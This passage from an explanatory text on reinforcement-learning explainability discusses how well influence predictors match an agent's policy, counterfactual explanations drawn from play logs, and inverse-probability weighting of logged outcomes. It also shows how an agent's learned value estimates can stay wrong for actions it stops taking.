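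Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked whether the predictors reflect the agent's policy. In the grid world, a simple combination of the predictors' values selected the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. In a more complex game, the combined values differed from the agent's by an average of only 3.13% over nine runs. But the agent controlled those runs, so the result mostly covers states that it normally visits, and the alternative route in an explanation may lead to other states.

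### What logs can supply

A counterfactual explanation can use a real frame from a log of past play instead of a generated one. Olson and colleagues tried this as a comparison for their own method. To explain a state, they searched 25 million recorded steps of play for the most similar state in which the agent had taken a different action. Often no similar state with a different action existed, and the search returned frames with many more or fewer enemies, or even one from just after the game had restarted. Before seeing these explanations, 19 of 30 participants identified the flawed agent. Afterwards, 14 did, though the drop was not statistically significant.

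Logs can also be used to answer questions about consequences, provided the agent sometimes took the alternative action. As noted earlier, those cases can mislead if they come mostly from heavy traffic. Suppose a car meets a slowing vehicle 1,000 times in light traffic and 1,000 times in heavy traffic. Its policy is partly random and keeps the car in its lane with probability 0.01 in light traffic and 0.1 in heavy traffic. The log then contains about 10 cases of keeping the lane in light traffic, with journeys of 48 seconds, and about 100 in heavy traffic, with journeys of 70 seconds. The unweighted average over all these cases is 68 seconds.

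The analyst can correct this by giving each case a weight of one divided by the probability of its action. The light-traffic cases then count 100 times each and the heavy-traffic cases 10 times each, which gives an average of 59 seconds. That is what the car would have averaged over all 2,000 encounters if it had always kept its lane. The calculation uses only the policy's probabilities and a record of the outcomes, so it doesn't require a model of the environment.

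If the policy never keeps its lane in light traffic, weighting the data cannot make up for the missing cases. The problem also grows quickly with the length of the alternative. A sequence of ten actions, each with probability 0.1, will appear in only about one run in ten billion. Logged data are therefore most useful for single decisions or whole manoeuvres that the agent makes in different ways, though even then they give only averages.

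### Value estimates are predictions too

Methods that work from an agent's value estimates still depend on accurate predictions, even without a simulator. Q(s, a) is a prediction of what will follow an action. The agent learned it from experience, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as an environment model.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an example that came up in a study of 124 people. The agent played a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging allies. The trained agent apparently never attacked an ally unless it had no other option, but its reward bars showed large expected losses from harming allies, even for many attacks on enemies.

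Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, which learns the value of how the agent behaves while exploring. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its allies. Its estimates still included those accidents after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the error. All eight had seen the reward bars, which made the error possible to find, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

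The bars accurately showed what the agent expected, and those expectations determined its choices. A simulation with perfect predictions would not have revealed those expectations, because it would have shown that attacking an enemy seldom led to harm for allies later. But the bars would have misled a user who read them as a forecast of the game.

Errors about actions that the agent avoids can last especially long. Suppose a driverless car stayed behind slowing vehicles only early in its training, when it still braked badly, and learned to expect a 70-second journey if it stayed in its lane. With its present skill, that journey would take 52 seconds. The car now always changes lanes, so it gets no experience that could correct the estimate. Its reward bars would show that changing lanes saves 27 seconds, when it really saves nine. If the car had been too optimistic about staying in its lane,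 it would probably have tried it again during training and corrected the error.

Training more models on the same experience won't reveal such an error. Alabdulkarim and colleagues note that both the policy and the influence predictors are more prone to error in states the agent seldom visits, because the policy determines which states both learn from. Close agreement between the policy and the predictors therefore shows that the predictors describe the agent well, even where the agent is wrong about the world.

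Generated counterfactual states come closer to avoiding the need to simulate the environment, because the analyst can check the agent's choice by running the policy. The analyst needs to know about the environment only to judge whether the state could occur. An analyst can check a value estimate for the action the agent took by comparing the expected reward with the reward it then received, averaged over many similar decisions. To check the estimate for the other action, someone has to try that action in the real environment or in a simulator.
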